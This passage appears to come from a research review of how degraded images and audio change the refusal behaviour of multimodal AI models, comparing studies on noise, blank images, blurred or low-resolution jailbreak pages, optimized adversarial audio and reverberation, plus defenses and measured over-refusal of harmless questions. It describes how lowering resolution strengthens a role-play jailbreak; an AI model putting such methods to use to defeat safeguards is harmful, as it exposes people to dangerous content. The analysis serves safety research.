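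| MiniGPT-4 | 34.8 → 44.1% | 41.3 → 43.7% | 16.0 → 16.5% |

In the InternVL2 row, ordinary safety training nearly halved the rate on clean images, but noise undid more than half of that improvement. A developer who tested only clean images would have thought the model much safer than it was. Noise raised the rate by 12.2 points after ordinary safety training, but by only 4.6 points when the training included noise.

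It isn't clear that the noise in training caused the improvement, because the two versions also learned from different safety examples. Training on Robust-VLGuard without noise would help separate the two effects, but the paper's follow-up experiments vary only the mix of data and the length of training. In MiniGPT-4, VLGuard training alone reduced the increase under noise from 9.3 points to 2.4, though the clean rate went up. In InternVL2, the remaining increase of 4.6 points is not clearly smaller than the original model's 6.7. Robust-VLGuard preserved more general ability, with InternVL2 scoring 56.2 on MM-Vet compared with 42.9 for the VLGuard version. Training on noisy images probably helps and has little downside, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the noise.

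### Blank and noisy images in early models

Wang and colleagues had no text-only condition. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024) had already tested all four conditions on three older models in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*. They used 1,110 malicious requests from the VLSafe dataset, each with a harmless photograph, and 330 jailbreak prompts from the JailbreakLLMs dataset, which they paired with photographs themselves. Llama-3.1-8B judged whether each reply was safe. The researchers treat a safe reply as equivalent to a refusal. The table gives the percentage of unsafe replies.

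| Model and dataset | Text only | Blank image | Clean photograph | Noisy photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, VLSafe | 1.9 | 56.9 | 61.5 | 57.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, VLSafe | 0.7 | 38.5 | 31.8 | 32.9 |
| ShareGPT4V, VLSafe | 4.1 | 52.4 | 57.1 | 55.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, JailbreakLLMs | 12.7 | 23.9 | 21.5 | 25.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, JailbreakLLMs | 3.0 | 16.3 | 12.4 | 14.8 |
| ShareGPT4V, JailbreakLLMs | 10.2 | 23.9 | 19.3 | 24.2 |

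Attaching a blank image made these models much less likely to refuse harmful requests. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe replies to 2 percent of the VLSafe requests as plain text and to 57 percent with a blank image attached. Adding noise to a photograph made little further difference. It changed the unsafe reply rate by between −4.3 and +1.1 percentage points on VLSafe and raised it by 2.4 to 4.9 points on JailbreakLLMs. JailbreakLLMs has so few prompts that the standard error is about 3 points, so none of those increases is clear on its own.

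All three models are built on Vicuna, an open language model from 2023. Li and colleagues found that many newer models reliably refuse typed harmful requests whatever image comes with them. The experiment is still useful because it separates the effect of an image from the effect of noise.

### Why an image might weaken refusal

One explanation is the modality gap, the distance between the vectors a model produces for images and those it produces for words. The gap arises because developers usually train the image encoder and the language model separately. If the gap is wide, refusal learned from text may not carry over to inputs with an image. Consistent with this, Liu and colleagues found that the internal states of their three models formed separate clusters for inputs with and without an image.

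Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, tested whether models with a wider gap between image and text vectors are less safe. In LLaVA, the distances between image and text vectors were more than 30 times those between text vectors. Across five older open models, the correlation between the size of the gap and the rate of unsafe replies was 0.71. With only five models, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.98, so the correlation could be due to chance.

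Their intervention is better evidence. While training the projector, they added a penalty equal to the average squared distance between every image vector and every text vector from the same example. On harmful typed requests paired with real photographs that matched their subject, the penalty cut LLaVA's unsafe replies from 68.3 to 52.0 percent. The text-only rate was 26.1 percent, so the penalty recovered about 40 percent of the lost safety. Averaged over their seven tests, several of which put the harmful content in the image, it recovered only about 15 percent. The modality gap is probably a cause in these models, but not the only one.

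Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025) propose a more specific cause in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*. They argue that an image shifts the model's internal state toward the region where harmless requests normally lie. They trained a simple classifier on the internal states of LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4 to tell harmful from harmless typed requests, and it was about 90 percent accurate in the middle layers. When they applied it to equivalent requests with images, it labeled about 95 percent of the harmless requests as safe, but also about 70 percent of the harmful ones.

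Zou and colleagues also measured the direction of the shift. They subtracted the model's average internal state for harmful text from its average state for harmless text, then compared the result with the change in the average state when an image replaces its caption. The cosine similarity of the two is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. It was above 0.7 for the harmful requests that the model went on to answer and below 0.2 for those it refused. Blank images also shifted the state toward the harmless side. Zou and colleagues describe a clear correlation between the shift and harmful answers, but it rests on four groups of requests per model, and one of the groups combines two of the others.

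Interventions support this account as well. Liu and colleagues took the difference between a model's internal state for text alone and its state for the same text with a meaningless image, and used it to correct the state for the real input:

corrected state = original state + α × (state for text alone − state with a meaningless image)

Applying a separate correction to each request cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe replies on VLSafe from 61.5 to 3.2 percent, close to the text-only rate. This is strong evidence that the shift causes the lost refusals in that model. But a correction that makes a model refuse nearly every harmful request may also make it refuse harmless ones. The researchers tested general ability, and the model's score on science questions fell from 68.0 to 66.1. They did not test harmless questions on sensitive subjects, where over-refusal is most likely.

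These explanations concern the effect of attaching an image and have little bearing on noise. Liu and colleagues' clusters separate text-only inputs from inputs that combine text with an image, whether the image is a photograph, a noisy photograph or a blank. None of the three papers shows that noise moves the internal state further toward the safe side than a clean photograph does. The explanations also predict that attaching an image will weaken refusal, but in newer models it often does not.

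### Blank images that strengthen refusal

When Zhang and colleagues attached a blank white image to harmless but sensitive questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o-mini refused far more of them. Liu and colleagues had found that the same kind of image had the opposite effect. The two experiments had similar designs, so the conflict probably reflects a real difference between models.

Zhang and colleagues sent each of 100 prompts twice, with and without the image. The text was identical both times, and so was the image file for every prompt, so the image carried no information about any particular request. They ran the two versions together, because hosted models can give different answers to the same input even on their most repeatable setting. They then counted only the prompts on which the outcome changed. Of 100 harmful requests, 18 drew a harmful answer from Claude as plain text but not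 with the blank image, and none changed the other way. If the image had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction, and the chance of all 18 going the same way would be

2 × (1/2)¹⁸ ≈ 0.000008

Five of GPT-4o-mini's answers changed, all toward safety. The same calculation gives p = 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The drop of 5 to 18 points in harmful answers is therefore well supported for Claude but less certain at the lower end of that range.

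The original 100 harmless questions covered only deception and harassment, because the researchers took them from the top of a file sorted by topic. When they repeated the test with 300 questions on ten topics, the increases were slightly larger, at 52 points for Claude and 36 for GPT-4o-mini.

Several controls rule out simpler explanations:

- **The particular image.** A line drawing of a rabbit raised refusals too, by 48 points in Claude and 31 in GPT-4o-mini.
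- **Longer inputs.** In Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, a large blank image takes up about 2,300 tokens (the units in which a model processes its input). Filler text of the same length left refusals of the harmless questions at 54 percent, while the image raised them to 86.
- **Hidden filters on hosted services.** Qwen3-VL-8B showed a large effect on the researchers' own computers, with no filter. Gemma 3 12B behaved almost identically there and on a commercial service.
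- **The mention of an image.** When the instructions to Qwen3-VL-8B mentioned an image in both conditions, actually attaching one still raised refusals from 59 to 79 percent.

Telling the models to ignore the image removed only about a quarter of the effect. The blank image barely affected Gemini 2.5 Flash, but its refusal rate rose from 14 to 40 percent when it was told to disregard an attachment that did not exist. Adding an instruction to respond to the text accounted for 10 points of that 26-point rise.

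Irrelevant features of the image also affected refusals. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's refusal rate was 22 points higher with a black image than with a white one of the same size. In Qwen3-VL-8B, refusals rose steadily with the size of the blank image, whether it was white, gray or black. GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate hardly varied between the images. The study's only test of ordinary damage was JPEG compression of a picture of a caption. Compression reduced refusals by 1 to 7 points in three hosted models, a small change compared with the effect of attaching the picture in GPT-4o-mini and Flash-Lite.

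This table gives results for nine of the models, first without an image and then with a blank one:

| Model | Harmless sensitive questions refused | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 → 63% | 18 → 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12 → 46% | 6 → 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11 → 34% | 11 → 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16 → 13% | 14 → 13% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 53 → 82% | 2 → 1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38 → 37% | 4 → 7% |
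| InternVL3-8B | 48 → 55% | 5 → 2% |
| Pixtral-12B | 4 → 2% | 48 → 81% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 10 → 2% | 37 → 76% |

The LLaVA result agrees with Liu and colleagues, who also tested that model. LLaVA's replies to 39 requests changed from safe to harmful, and none changed from harmful to safe. Pixtral and LLaVA also refused harmful text least often to begin with. A plausible interpretation is that an image weakens refusal in models whose safety training was light or used only text, and that later developers overcorrected by training their models to be more cautious with images. Zhang and colleagues could not test this. In the Qwen family, the increase in over-refusal was 8, 1 and 28 points in three successive generations, but each release also changed the image encoder and the training data.

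### How much of a noise effect is an image effect

Comparing responses to noisy photographs with responses to text alone can greatly overstate the effect of noise. In Liu and colleagues' data, adding a noisy photograph raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate of unsafe replies on VLSafe by 55 points, but adding a clean photograph raised it by 60. Attaching a clean photograph accounts for essentially the whole change on VLSafe in all three models, and for 65 to 80 percent of it on JailbreakLLMs, where the rest is within sampling error. These percentages apply only to those older models. In a model like Claude Sonnet 4.6, where attaching a blank image makes harmful answers rarer, the same comparison could hide a harmful effect of noise.

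Wang and colleagues avoided this mistake by attaching an image in both conditions, so the presence of an image can't explain their increases of 2 to 9 points. But they can't rule out that any change to the picture would have had a similar effect. When Zhang and colleagues replaced one line drawing or caption with another of the same kind and size, refusals of harmless questions differed by 2 to 14 points, although some of that is chance, with about 100 prompts per picture. Zhang and colleagues used different models and a different measure, but the range is close to that of the noise effects.

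The steady rise with noise strength in the four newer models suggests that noise has some effect of its own, because swapping pictures at random would not produce such a consistent order. To measure this effect properly, researchers would need to add noise to many photographs and compare the resulting change with the difference between clean photographs. They should also score refusals of harmful requests, since the evidence for a separate noise effect comes almost entirely from toxic language.

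## Experiments in which the degraded image carries the harmful content

When the image contains the harmful request, blur can reduce harmful answers by making the request harder to read, or increase them by making the model less likely to refuse. Song and colleagues tested for both effects by measuring how much of each page a model could read and how often it gave a harmful answer.

### Printed requests at nine resolutions

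The researchers took 994 distinct harmful requests from three standard collections, rewrote them with a published role-play jailbreak and kept 770. They printed each one on a plain page and saved it at nine resolutions, from illegible to sharp, making 6,930 images. They gave ten models the images with a short instruction to answer the question in the picture. The study was prompted by a technique that turns text into compact images to reduce the computation needed to process long documents. The same loss of detail occurs when a service shrinks a user's photograph.

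Three language models judged the replies and agreed on 95.9 percent of them. Human experts decided the rest. A manual check of 200 unanimous verdicts found no errors, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.5 percent. The judge models' instructions include the reply but not the request, so a harmful answer to a misread question would also count as harmful.

To measure reading, Song and colleagues asked each model to transcribe the pages and compared the result with the original:

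transcription accuracy = 1 − (number of wrong words ÷ number of words on the page)

The reported results fall into three regimes, which are easiest to see in Claude Sonnet 4.5. At the lowest resolutions, the model read fewer than half the words and almost never gave a harmful answer. At intermediate resolutions, it read about 90 percent of the words and gave harmful answers to 30 to 43 percent of the requests. On the sharpest pages, it read 99 percent of the words and refused almost every request. PaddleOCR, a separate text reader, recovered only 66 percent of the words on the intermediate-resolution pages.

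This table shows the harmful-response rate for all ten models. The "readable, degraded" column is an average calculated from the paper's detailed results. It includes every resolution, except the sharpest, at which the model transcribed at least 80 percent of the words.

| Model | Typed text | Sharpest page | Readable, degraded pages (average) | Worst resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 20.1% | 42.9% |
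| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.0% | 0.0% | 9.0% | 40.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.7% | 2.1% | 12.9% | 32.5% |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 17.3% | 4.7% | 10.1% | 47.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 31.4% | 35.1% | 54.0% | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 35.3% | 44.5% | 58.8% | 70.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 36.7% | 46.4% | 76.6% | 86.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.5% | 48.1% | 50.8% | 57.5% |
| GLM-4.5V | 29.2% | 58.3% | 53.5% | 66.7% |
| Intern-S1 | 90.8% | 90.0% | 92.7% | 95.0% |

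The third regime, in which sharp pages restore refusals, is clear in only four models: the two Claude models, GPT-4.1 and Doubao. The Qwen models improve on sharp pages but still give harmful answers to at least a third of the requests. Gemini, GLM-4.5V and Intern-S1 behave almost the same on readable degraded pages as on sharp ones, so their main weakness is the role-play.

The results for those last three may also rest on fewer requests than the paper states. For GLM-4.5V and Intern-S1, 16 of the 18 nonzero rates are multiples of 1/120, which would be very unlikely with 770 requests. Gemini's rates of 47.5 and 57.5 percent are also multiples of 1/120. With 120 requests, the standard error of that 10-point difference would be about 6 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

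### How much of the effect is degradation

In Song and colleagues' main table, the harmful-response rate across the ten models is on average 30 points higher at each model's worst resolution than with typed text. This increase combines the effects of the role-play, a search over nine resolutions, the switch from text to an image, and the loss of detail.

Typed text is a poor baseline because switching to an image can itself raise or lower the rate of harmful responses. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* reports that writing the whole instruction as an image raised this rate by an average of 11.6 points over typed text on *MM-SafetyBench*, a set of harmful requests in 13 categories. In Song and colleagues' data, GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Doubao were safer with a sharp page than with typed text. Comparing degraded pages with sharp ones removes this effect. If the degraded rate is also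 averaged over readable pages instead of taken from the worst case, the mean increase falls from 30 points to 11. Changes for individual models range from an increase of 30 points for Qwen3-VL-32B to a decrease of 5 for GLM-4.5V.

Those 11 points still include the role-play. The paper reports a test without it for two models, using only the sharpest pages and a degraded setting:

| Request | Doubao, sharp → degraded | Qwen3-VL-235B, sharp → degraded |
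|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3.5 → 9.2% | 3.1 → 11.7% |
| Role-play | 4.7 → 47.1% | 35.1 → 67.4% |

The results for plain requests are the study's best evidence that ordinary loss of detail weakens refusal. If this test used all 770 requests, the increases of 6 and 9 points are more than four standard errors from zero. But these increases are much smaller than the headline results, and the degraded setting appears to be the one that worked best with the role-play.

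The two models also differ in how the jailbreak and the degradation combine. In Qwen3-VL, degradation multiplied the odds of a harmful reply (the number of harmful replies divided by the number of other replies) by about 4, with or without the role-play. In Doubao, it multiplied them by about 3 for plain requests and 18 for role-play. Doubao resisted the role-play on sharp pages and mostly resisted plain requests on degraded pages, but it did not resist the role-play on degraded pages.

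No published test has yet used plain requests and averaged the results over many levels of image damage. Such a test would estimate how often people get a harmful answer when they photograph a harmful question badly without trying to trick the model. Song and colleagues' results can't provide this estimate because they chose their nine resolutions to trace a curve rather than to match what users send. Their results show that someone with a working jailbreak can make it more effective by lowering the resolution.

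A page at low resolution is also a smaller image, and Zhang and colleagues found that the size of a blank image can change refusals. To control for size, Song and colleagues added empty space around the degraded pages until they were as large as the sharp ones. The padded pages used eight to ten times as many tokens, but the harmful-response rate changed little, from 47.1 to 42.1 percent in Doubao and from 67.4 to 69.4 percent in Qwen3-VL. Image size therefore doesn't explain the effect in these two models.

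Controls like this are necessary because small differences in how an image is constructed can greatly change the results. Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026), in *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, compared two versions of a jailbreak image that differed in padding and borders. Gemma-3-4B's harmful-response rates for the two versions differed by 19 points, more than the average effect of degradation calculated above. The gap comes from one run on one model, so its exact size is uncertain.

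### Blur, noise and contrary results

Song and colleagues also damaged sharp pages in other ways. Qwen3-VL's harmful-response rate rose from 8.1 percent at baseline to 12.9 percent with noise, 14.7 percent with parts of the page blocked out, 17.8 percent with warped text and 64.9 percent with blur. Doubao's rate rose from 3.5 percent to 9.5 percent with noise and 46.9 percent with blur. If these figures are taken at face value, blur is by far the most dangerous of these kinds of damage.

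The 8.1 percent baseline for Qwen3-VL matches neither of the rates that the rest of the paper reports for sharp pages, which are 3.1 percent for plain requests and 35.1 percent for role-play. If these tests used role-play, noise made the model safer. If they used plain requests, it is odd that blur had a far larger effect than low resolution, which produced only 11.7 percent. The blur results for both models are within 3 points of their results for role-play at low resolution, while the results for other kinds of damage look more like those for plain requests. Perhaps the blur test used role-play and the others did not. Until someone resolves this, the gap between blur and noise is not good evidence about which is worse.

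A separate study found almost no sign that degradation weakens refusal. Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026), in *Reading Between the Pixels*, printed 1,000 jailbreak prompts as black text on white pages and tested four models. They accessed the three hosted models with the provider's extra safety filters turned off. The table shows harmful-response rates:

| Model | Clear | Noise | Low contrast | Moderate blur | Heavy blur |
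|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 5.1% | 7.6% | 5.5% | 2.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.0% | 16.6% | 14.9% | 14.9% | 0.7% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 74.5% | 74.4% | 75.4% | 73.5% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 43.4% | 41.8% | 41.7% | 38.3% | 25.2% |

Heavy blur sharply reduced harmful answers in every model, and the milder degradations had little effect. The researchers tested the same kind of clear page in two parts of the study, and the results differed by 1 to 5 points. Most of the changes under noise, low contrast and moderate blur were no larger than that.

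They also varied the size of the print, which is close to varying the resolution. Claude's harmful-response rate rose from 1 percent with the smallest print to 22 percent, then dropped to between 16 and 19 percent and stayed there as the print grew larger. Song and colleagues tested the same Claude model, but found that the rate peaked at 43 percent and then fell to zero.

The wording of the requests is probably the main reason for the conflict. Balakrishnan and colleagues used several kinds of jailbreak, and 23 percent of their prompts contained strings of characters that a program had optimized to make a model comply. These strings probably stop working when the model misreads a few characters, whereas a role-play written in ordinary sentences can still work after many errors. Their jailbreaks also worked on Claude with clear pages, so there was less refusal for degradation to weaken. The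 judge also applied a broad standard, counting any reply with information that could help someone with harmful intent.

Balakrishnan and colleagues did not test whether the models could transcribe the pages, so their flat rates of harmful answers could hide a weakness in refusal. Claude gave harmful answers to 14.9 percent of the moderately blurred pages. If it could read only 80 percent of those pages, that would be about 18.6 percent of the readable ones, roughly the same as on clear pages. If it could read only 60 percent, the rate would be 25 percent, a clear increase. The researchers also used separate embedding models to measure the distance between each image's vector and the vector for the same words typed out. Across the ten versions of the page, greater distance correlated with fewer harmful answers (between −0.72 and −0.89 with one of these embedding models). The simplest reading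 is that models follow a harmful instruction less often when they can't make it out.

The two studies show that a degraded page weakens refusal for some models and some wordings, but they don't support a general rule. The effect can be large when the request is already a jailbreak. For plain requests, the only results are Song and colleagues' increases of 6 and 9 points.

### When the signal of harm appears

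Song and colleagues looked inside a model for an explanation. A language model processes its input in a series of layers, each of which turns one set of vectors into another. For every layer, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from the vector whether the input is harmful:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the model's internal vector at that layer, w and b are values learned in training, and σ converts the result into a probability p. The probe labels the input harmful if p is above 0.5. The researchers used 120 harmful and 120 harmless texts, training on 80 percent of them and testing on the rest. They then applied the probes to images without further training.

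In the early layers, the probes labeled sharp harmful pages as harmful, but degraded harmful pages resembled harmless inputs. The degraded pages showed a clear signal of harm only in the deeper layers. Song and colleagues conclude that refusal depends mainly on the early layers, so a signal that appears only in the deeper ones doesn't trigger it. Their broader explanation, which they call "cognitive overload," is that deciphering the letters uses up resources the model would otherwise use to check whether the request is safe.

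The delay is plausible, but the probes are weaker evidence for it than they seem. Each was trained on only 192 texts and then applied to images. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* reports that, in the tested models, harmless and harmful images both lay toward the refusal side of the text data and separated properly only after the researchers subtracted the average vector for plain colored images. A probe trained on text may therefore respond partly to the fact that the input is an image, and degradation could change that response without affecting how the model represents the request's harmfulness. Applying the same degradation to harmless pages would show whether their probe scores shift too.

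The paper defines the vector as the state at the last token of the model's response, though there is some doubt about this. If the definition is correct, the probe may be detecting whether the model has already written a refusal or an answer, rather than why it refused or answered.

Even if the delay is real, it could arise without overload, or any competition for resources. A model may need more layers to work out what blurred letters say, and it can't recognize a request as harmful until it has read it. Adding tokens didn't help in the padding test, but the extra tokens held only blank space, so the result is weak evidence for or against overload.

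Partial reading is another simple explanation. At 90 percent accuracy, a model misreads one word in ten, and some of those will be words that usually trigger refusal. It may still infer what to write about from the surrounding sentences. Li and colleagues provide some support for this. When the typed question was neutral, the models they tested refused harmful text inside images more often than harmful pictures. InternVL3.5-8B, for example, refused 89 percent of the time with text and 58 percent with pictures. None of these images was degraded, but if readable words trigger refusal, misreading some of them should make refusal less likely.

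Another possible explanation is that degraded pages are unfamiliar, since a model can learn to read poor images without learning to refuse the requests in them. Song and colleagues reject this explanation because the vectors for degraded and sharp pages overlapped on a t-SNE plot, which draws high-dimensional data in two dimensions. Such a plot keeps similar items close together but distorts larger distances, and the overlap may mainly reflect the pages' shared wording. The vectors could be similar overall and still differ along the direction that controls refusal.

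To separate overload from partial reading, researchers could type out a harmful request in full and, in the same message, ask the model to transcribe a blurred but harmless page. The extra work should weaken refusal if overload is the cause, but should make no difference if partial reading is, because the harmful words are clear. For now, partial reading and unfamiliarity are better explanations because they require fewer assumptions, and both may contribute.

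### Transcribing before answering

Song and colleagues' defense is an instruction that makes the model work in three steps. It transcribes the page, judges whether the transcribed text is harmful, and then either refuses or answers. They write this as

P(R, S, T | I) = P(T | I) × P(S | T) × P(R | S, T)

where I is the image, T the transcription, S the safety judgment and R the reply. The idea is that the model makes its judgment from text, where its safety training is strongest.

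The defense cut Qwen3-VL's harmful-response rate on degraded pages from 67.4 percent to 4 percent. It caused no false refusals in Qwen3-VL, Doubao or GPT-4.1 on 300 harmless document questions, and all three models answered more accurately. GPT-4.1's score, which measures how closely an answer matches the correct text on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.21 to 0.36. The defense also made replies 102 percent longer on average, so they took more time and computing to generate.

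These are good results for such a simple measure, but they don't confirm overload. Qwen3-VL gave harmful answers to 35 percent of the requests on sharp pages without the defense and 4 percent on degraded pages with it, so the defense did much more than undo the degradation. An explicit instruction to check for harm probably counters the role-play as well. Finding out what transcription adds would require comparing the full defense with an instruction only to check for harm.

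The equation also describes a stricter separation than the model has. It leaves the image out of the last two terms, but the image is still in the model's input while it generates its judgment and reply. A developer could enforce the separation by sending only the transcription to a second model, though this would lose anything on the page that isn't text. Whether one model or two are used, a misread word can lead to a wrong judgment. The 300 harmless questions were ordinary document questions, so they don't test whether the defense causes over-refusal on sensitive subjects.

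### Describing harmful and harmless pages

DUAL-Bench, from Ren and colleagues, shows 18 models pages that each contain a harmful or harmless instruction. The typed request is always to describe the image. The ideal response to a harmful page is a description with a warning, so refusing counts as an error. The instructions form 1,200 matched pairs, such as a request for a napalm recipe and one for a lasagna recipe. Each page appears in its original form, with a photograph or noise in the background, rotated by 30 to 60 degrees, in smaller print, and in Chinese.

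Ren and colleagues report that noise raised GPT-4.1's refusals of harmful pages from 70 to 82 percent, while the GPT-5 and Gemini families stayed fairly stable. Their detailed results give a smaller increase, from 79.5 to 86.8 percent. The 70 percent figure appears to be GPT-4.1's average over all six versions of the page, so it isn't a proper baseline. The table shows refusal rates on harmful pages from the detailed results:

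| Model | Original | Photo background | Noise background | Rotated | Small print |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 79.5% | 80.3% | 86.8% | 63.5% | 70.2% |
| GPT-5 | 2.9% | 3.6% | 3.4% | 2.6% | 2.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.8% | 13.9% | 20.5% | 13.4% | 13.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.6% | 8.2% | 9.4% | 9.4% | 9.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 54.6% | 49.6% | 55.2% | 35.0% | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 49.7% | 12.6% | 17.3% | 18.5% | 20.6% |

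GPT-4.1's refusals rose by 7 points under noise, which is too much to be chance with 1,200 pages. The increase was almost entirely in refusals of harmful text, since refusals of harmless pages only rose from about 0.8 to 1.1 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro's refusals rose nearly as much as GPT-4.1's, so the Gemini family was not uniformly stable.

Noise increased refusals of harmful pages in nine of the 18 models and reduced them in the other nine, with a drop of 32 points in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Rotation reduced refusals in all 18, though only slightly in some, and small print reduced them in 15. The paper's main text says that most changes increased refusals, but in these figures most changes reduced them.

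Describing a page is different from carrying out the instruction on it, so fewer refusals aren't necessarily a failure here. However, the models rarely added the warning that Ren and colleagues wanted, so in many cases where they stopped refusing, they described harmful text without a warning. This fits the idea that a page that is harder to read weakens the signal to refuse, but it is much weaker evidence that the same models would provide a napalm recipe.

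The changes to the pages only partly resemble sensor faults. Small print looks like text photographed from too far away, and people hold their phones at an angle, though rarely at 45 degrees. The noise is only behind the computer-drawn letters, whereas a camera in poor light adds noise to the letters too. The pages have no blur, dim lighting or JPEG compression, and the results don't separate mild changes from strong ones.

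Ren and colleagues tried a range of changes to the pages and kept those that interfered least with reading. Google's text reader handled the final pages almost perfectly, but that doesn't guarantee that every model could read them. In a preliminary check, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on harmless pages fell from 92 to 72 percent with small print.

### Photographs, low light and compression

No published experiment appears to test whether models still refuse harmful requests in dim photographs or photographs with ordinary JPEG compression. The studies above all use computer-generated pages of text, and models may respond differently to photographs of objects.

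Most research on these kinds of damage does not measure whether models refuse harmful requests. *DarkQA* (2025) tested whether models can answer simple questions about dark indoor scenes, and found that performance dropped even in GPT-4o, the best model tested. *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation* (2026) covers low light and motion blur, but its focus is road hazards. *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models* (2025) found that strong JPEG compression changed 16 percent of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers to ordinary questions. Refusals might change too, but nobody seems to have tested this.

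The closest evidence on compression concerns optimized attacks. *Benign-to-Toxic Jailbreaking* (2025) reports that JPEG compression made adversarial images less effective against LLaVA-1.5. Compression helped by damaging the attack, so the result doesn't show how compression affects safety behavior on ordinary photographs.

There is slightly more evidence of over-refusal. *Know What You do Not Know* (2025) collected more than 3,700 answers from GPT-4V, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini Pro Vision about images with three kinds of corruption at five severities. Gemini blocked eight harmless images on safety grounds, probably because it mistook the distorted pictures for explicit content. In an example from *SAVeS* (2026), a model correctly went ahead with a task in a household scene, but refused after the researchers added irrelevant circles or adversarial noise to the image. These cases show that altering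 an image can trigger a mistaken refusal, but not how often. The models in the larger study are also several generations old.

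## Experiments with degraded speech

Degraded audio, like blurred text, can make a request unintelligible, or it can leave the words intelligible but still make the model less likely to refuse. Most tests use synthetic voices and simulated degradation. Two of the main studies report opposite results for the same model.

### How a model takes in speech

A microphone records sound as a list of numbers, typically 16,000 per second for speech. Most models convert this list into a spectrogram, which shows how much energy the sound has at each frequency in each short slice of time. Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security*, distinguish systems by how the language model receives the speech. A cascaded system transcribes the speech and gives its language model only the text. A multimodal system such as Qwen2-Audio is built like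 a vision-language model, with an audio encoder and an adapter in place of the image encoder and projector. Other systems turn short stretches of sound into codes from a fixed list, and the language model handles these codes much like words.

Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRIT*, describe the multimodal design as an encoder E followed by a language model that writes its reply x one piece at a time from a recording a:

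P(x | a) = P(x₁ | E(a)) × P(x₂ | x₁, E(a)) × …

Degraded audio can therefore change the reply only by changing E(a). In a cascaded system, it has to change the transcript, but in a multimodal system it can shift the vectors even when the model could still transcribe every word.

Background noise adds to the speech signal and covers quiet sounds such as "f" and "s" first. Reverberation adds delayed copies of the speech itself:

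y(t) = h(0)x(t) + h(1)x(t − 1) + h(2)x(t − 2) + …

Here x is the original speech, and h is the room's impulse response, which is what a microphone there would record after one sharp click. Reflections smear each sound into the next, and talking louder doesn't help because the reflections get louder too. Codecs compress speech by discarding detail, and lost data packets leave gaps. A traditional telephone line also removes frequencies above about 3,400 hertz, which carry much of the difference between "f" and "s".

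### Random and optimized noise

Djanibekov and colleagues used synthetic voices to read 246 harmful questions to two open models, Qwen2-Audio and LLaMA-Omni. Neither model gave a reply that counted as harmful, with or without random noise added to the speech. The researchers then used full access to each model to search for noise that would make it comply. This optimized noise raised the harmful-response rate to 79 percent for Qwen2-Audio and 92 percent for LLaMA-Omni.

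According to the paper's stated limits, the random noise could change each point in the recording about twice as much as the optimized noise, so the difference in results comes from the pattern of the noise rather than its strength. This is the clearest case in speech of low average-case fragility alongside high adversarial fragility. However, a count of zero in 246 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.2 percent, and the test covers only one kind of noise.

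The optimized noise also made words harder to recognize than random noise did, especially sensitive words. Whisper, a widely used speech recognizer, got 0.3 to 4 percent of the words wrong under random noise, depending on the topic of the question, and 6 to 17 percent under optimized noise. In one recording it transcribed "bomb" as "van". The search may have succeeded partly by obscuring the words that usually trigger refusal, much as partial reading might explain the results for blurred pages.

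Ordinary noise can also disable the attack. Adding random noise to the attacked recordings cut Qwen2-Audio's harmful-response rate from 79 percent to between 1 and 4 percent, though it also made the model worse at ordinary tasks.

The scoring makes these figures less certain. A reply counted as harmful if it was the kind the attack aimed for, one that opens by agreeing to help. A harmful answer that didn't open with a phrase like "Sure, here is" could go uncounted, so zero percent does not mean that the models refused everything. The scoring can also count harmless replies as harmful. When asked for a book promoting illegal drugs, Qwen2-Audio agreed and then summarized *The Great Gatsby*, and the paper lists this among its successful attacks.

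The zero for LLaMA-Omni is especially doubtful. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, excluded the model from their main experiments because it refused almost none of their harmful requests, even in clean speech. It may often answer a request without first saying that it will. The result for Qwen2-Audio is more reliable, since another study with a different judge found a rate of 2 percent on clean English speech.

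### Reverberation

In *Multilingual and Multi-Accent Jailbreaking of Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2025) translated 520 harmful instructions into five languages, had synthetic voices read them in those languages and English, and played them to five open models. Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect unsafe content, judged the replies. Roh and colleagues present the sound effects they applied to the speech as attacks, but they did not search for effects that would make a model fail.

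Their headline result is an average rise of 27 points in the harmful-response rate, and 16 points in English. Both figures come from an impulse response based on the sound of a Teisco guitar, which is not something a voice assistant often has to cope with. The simulated room is more relevant. It raised the rate by 23 points on average and by 26 in English. This table gives the English results, with the averages for room and railway reverberation recalculated from the figures for each model:

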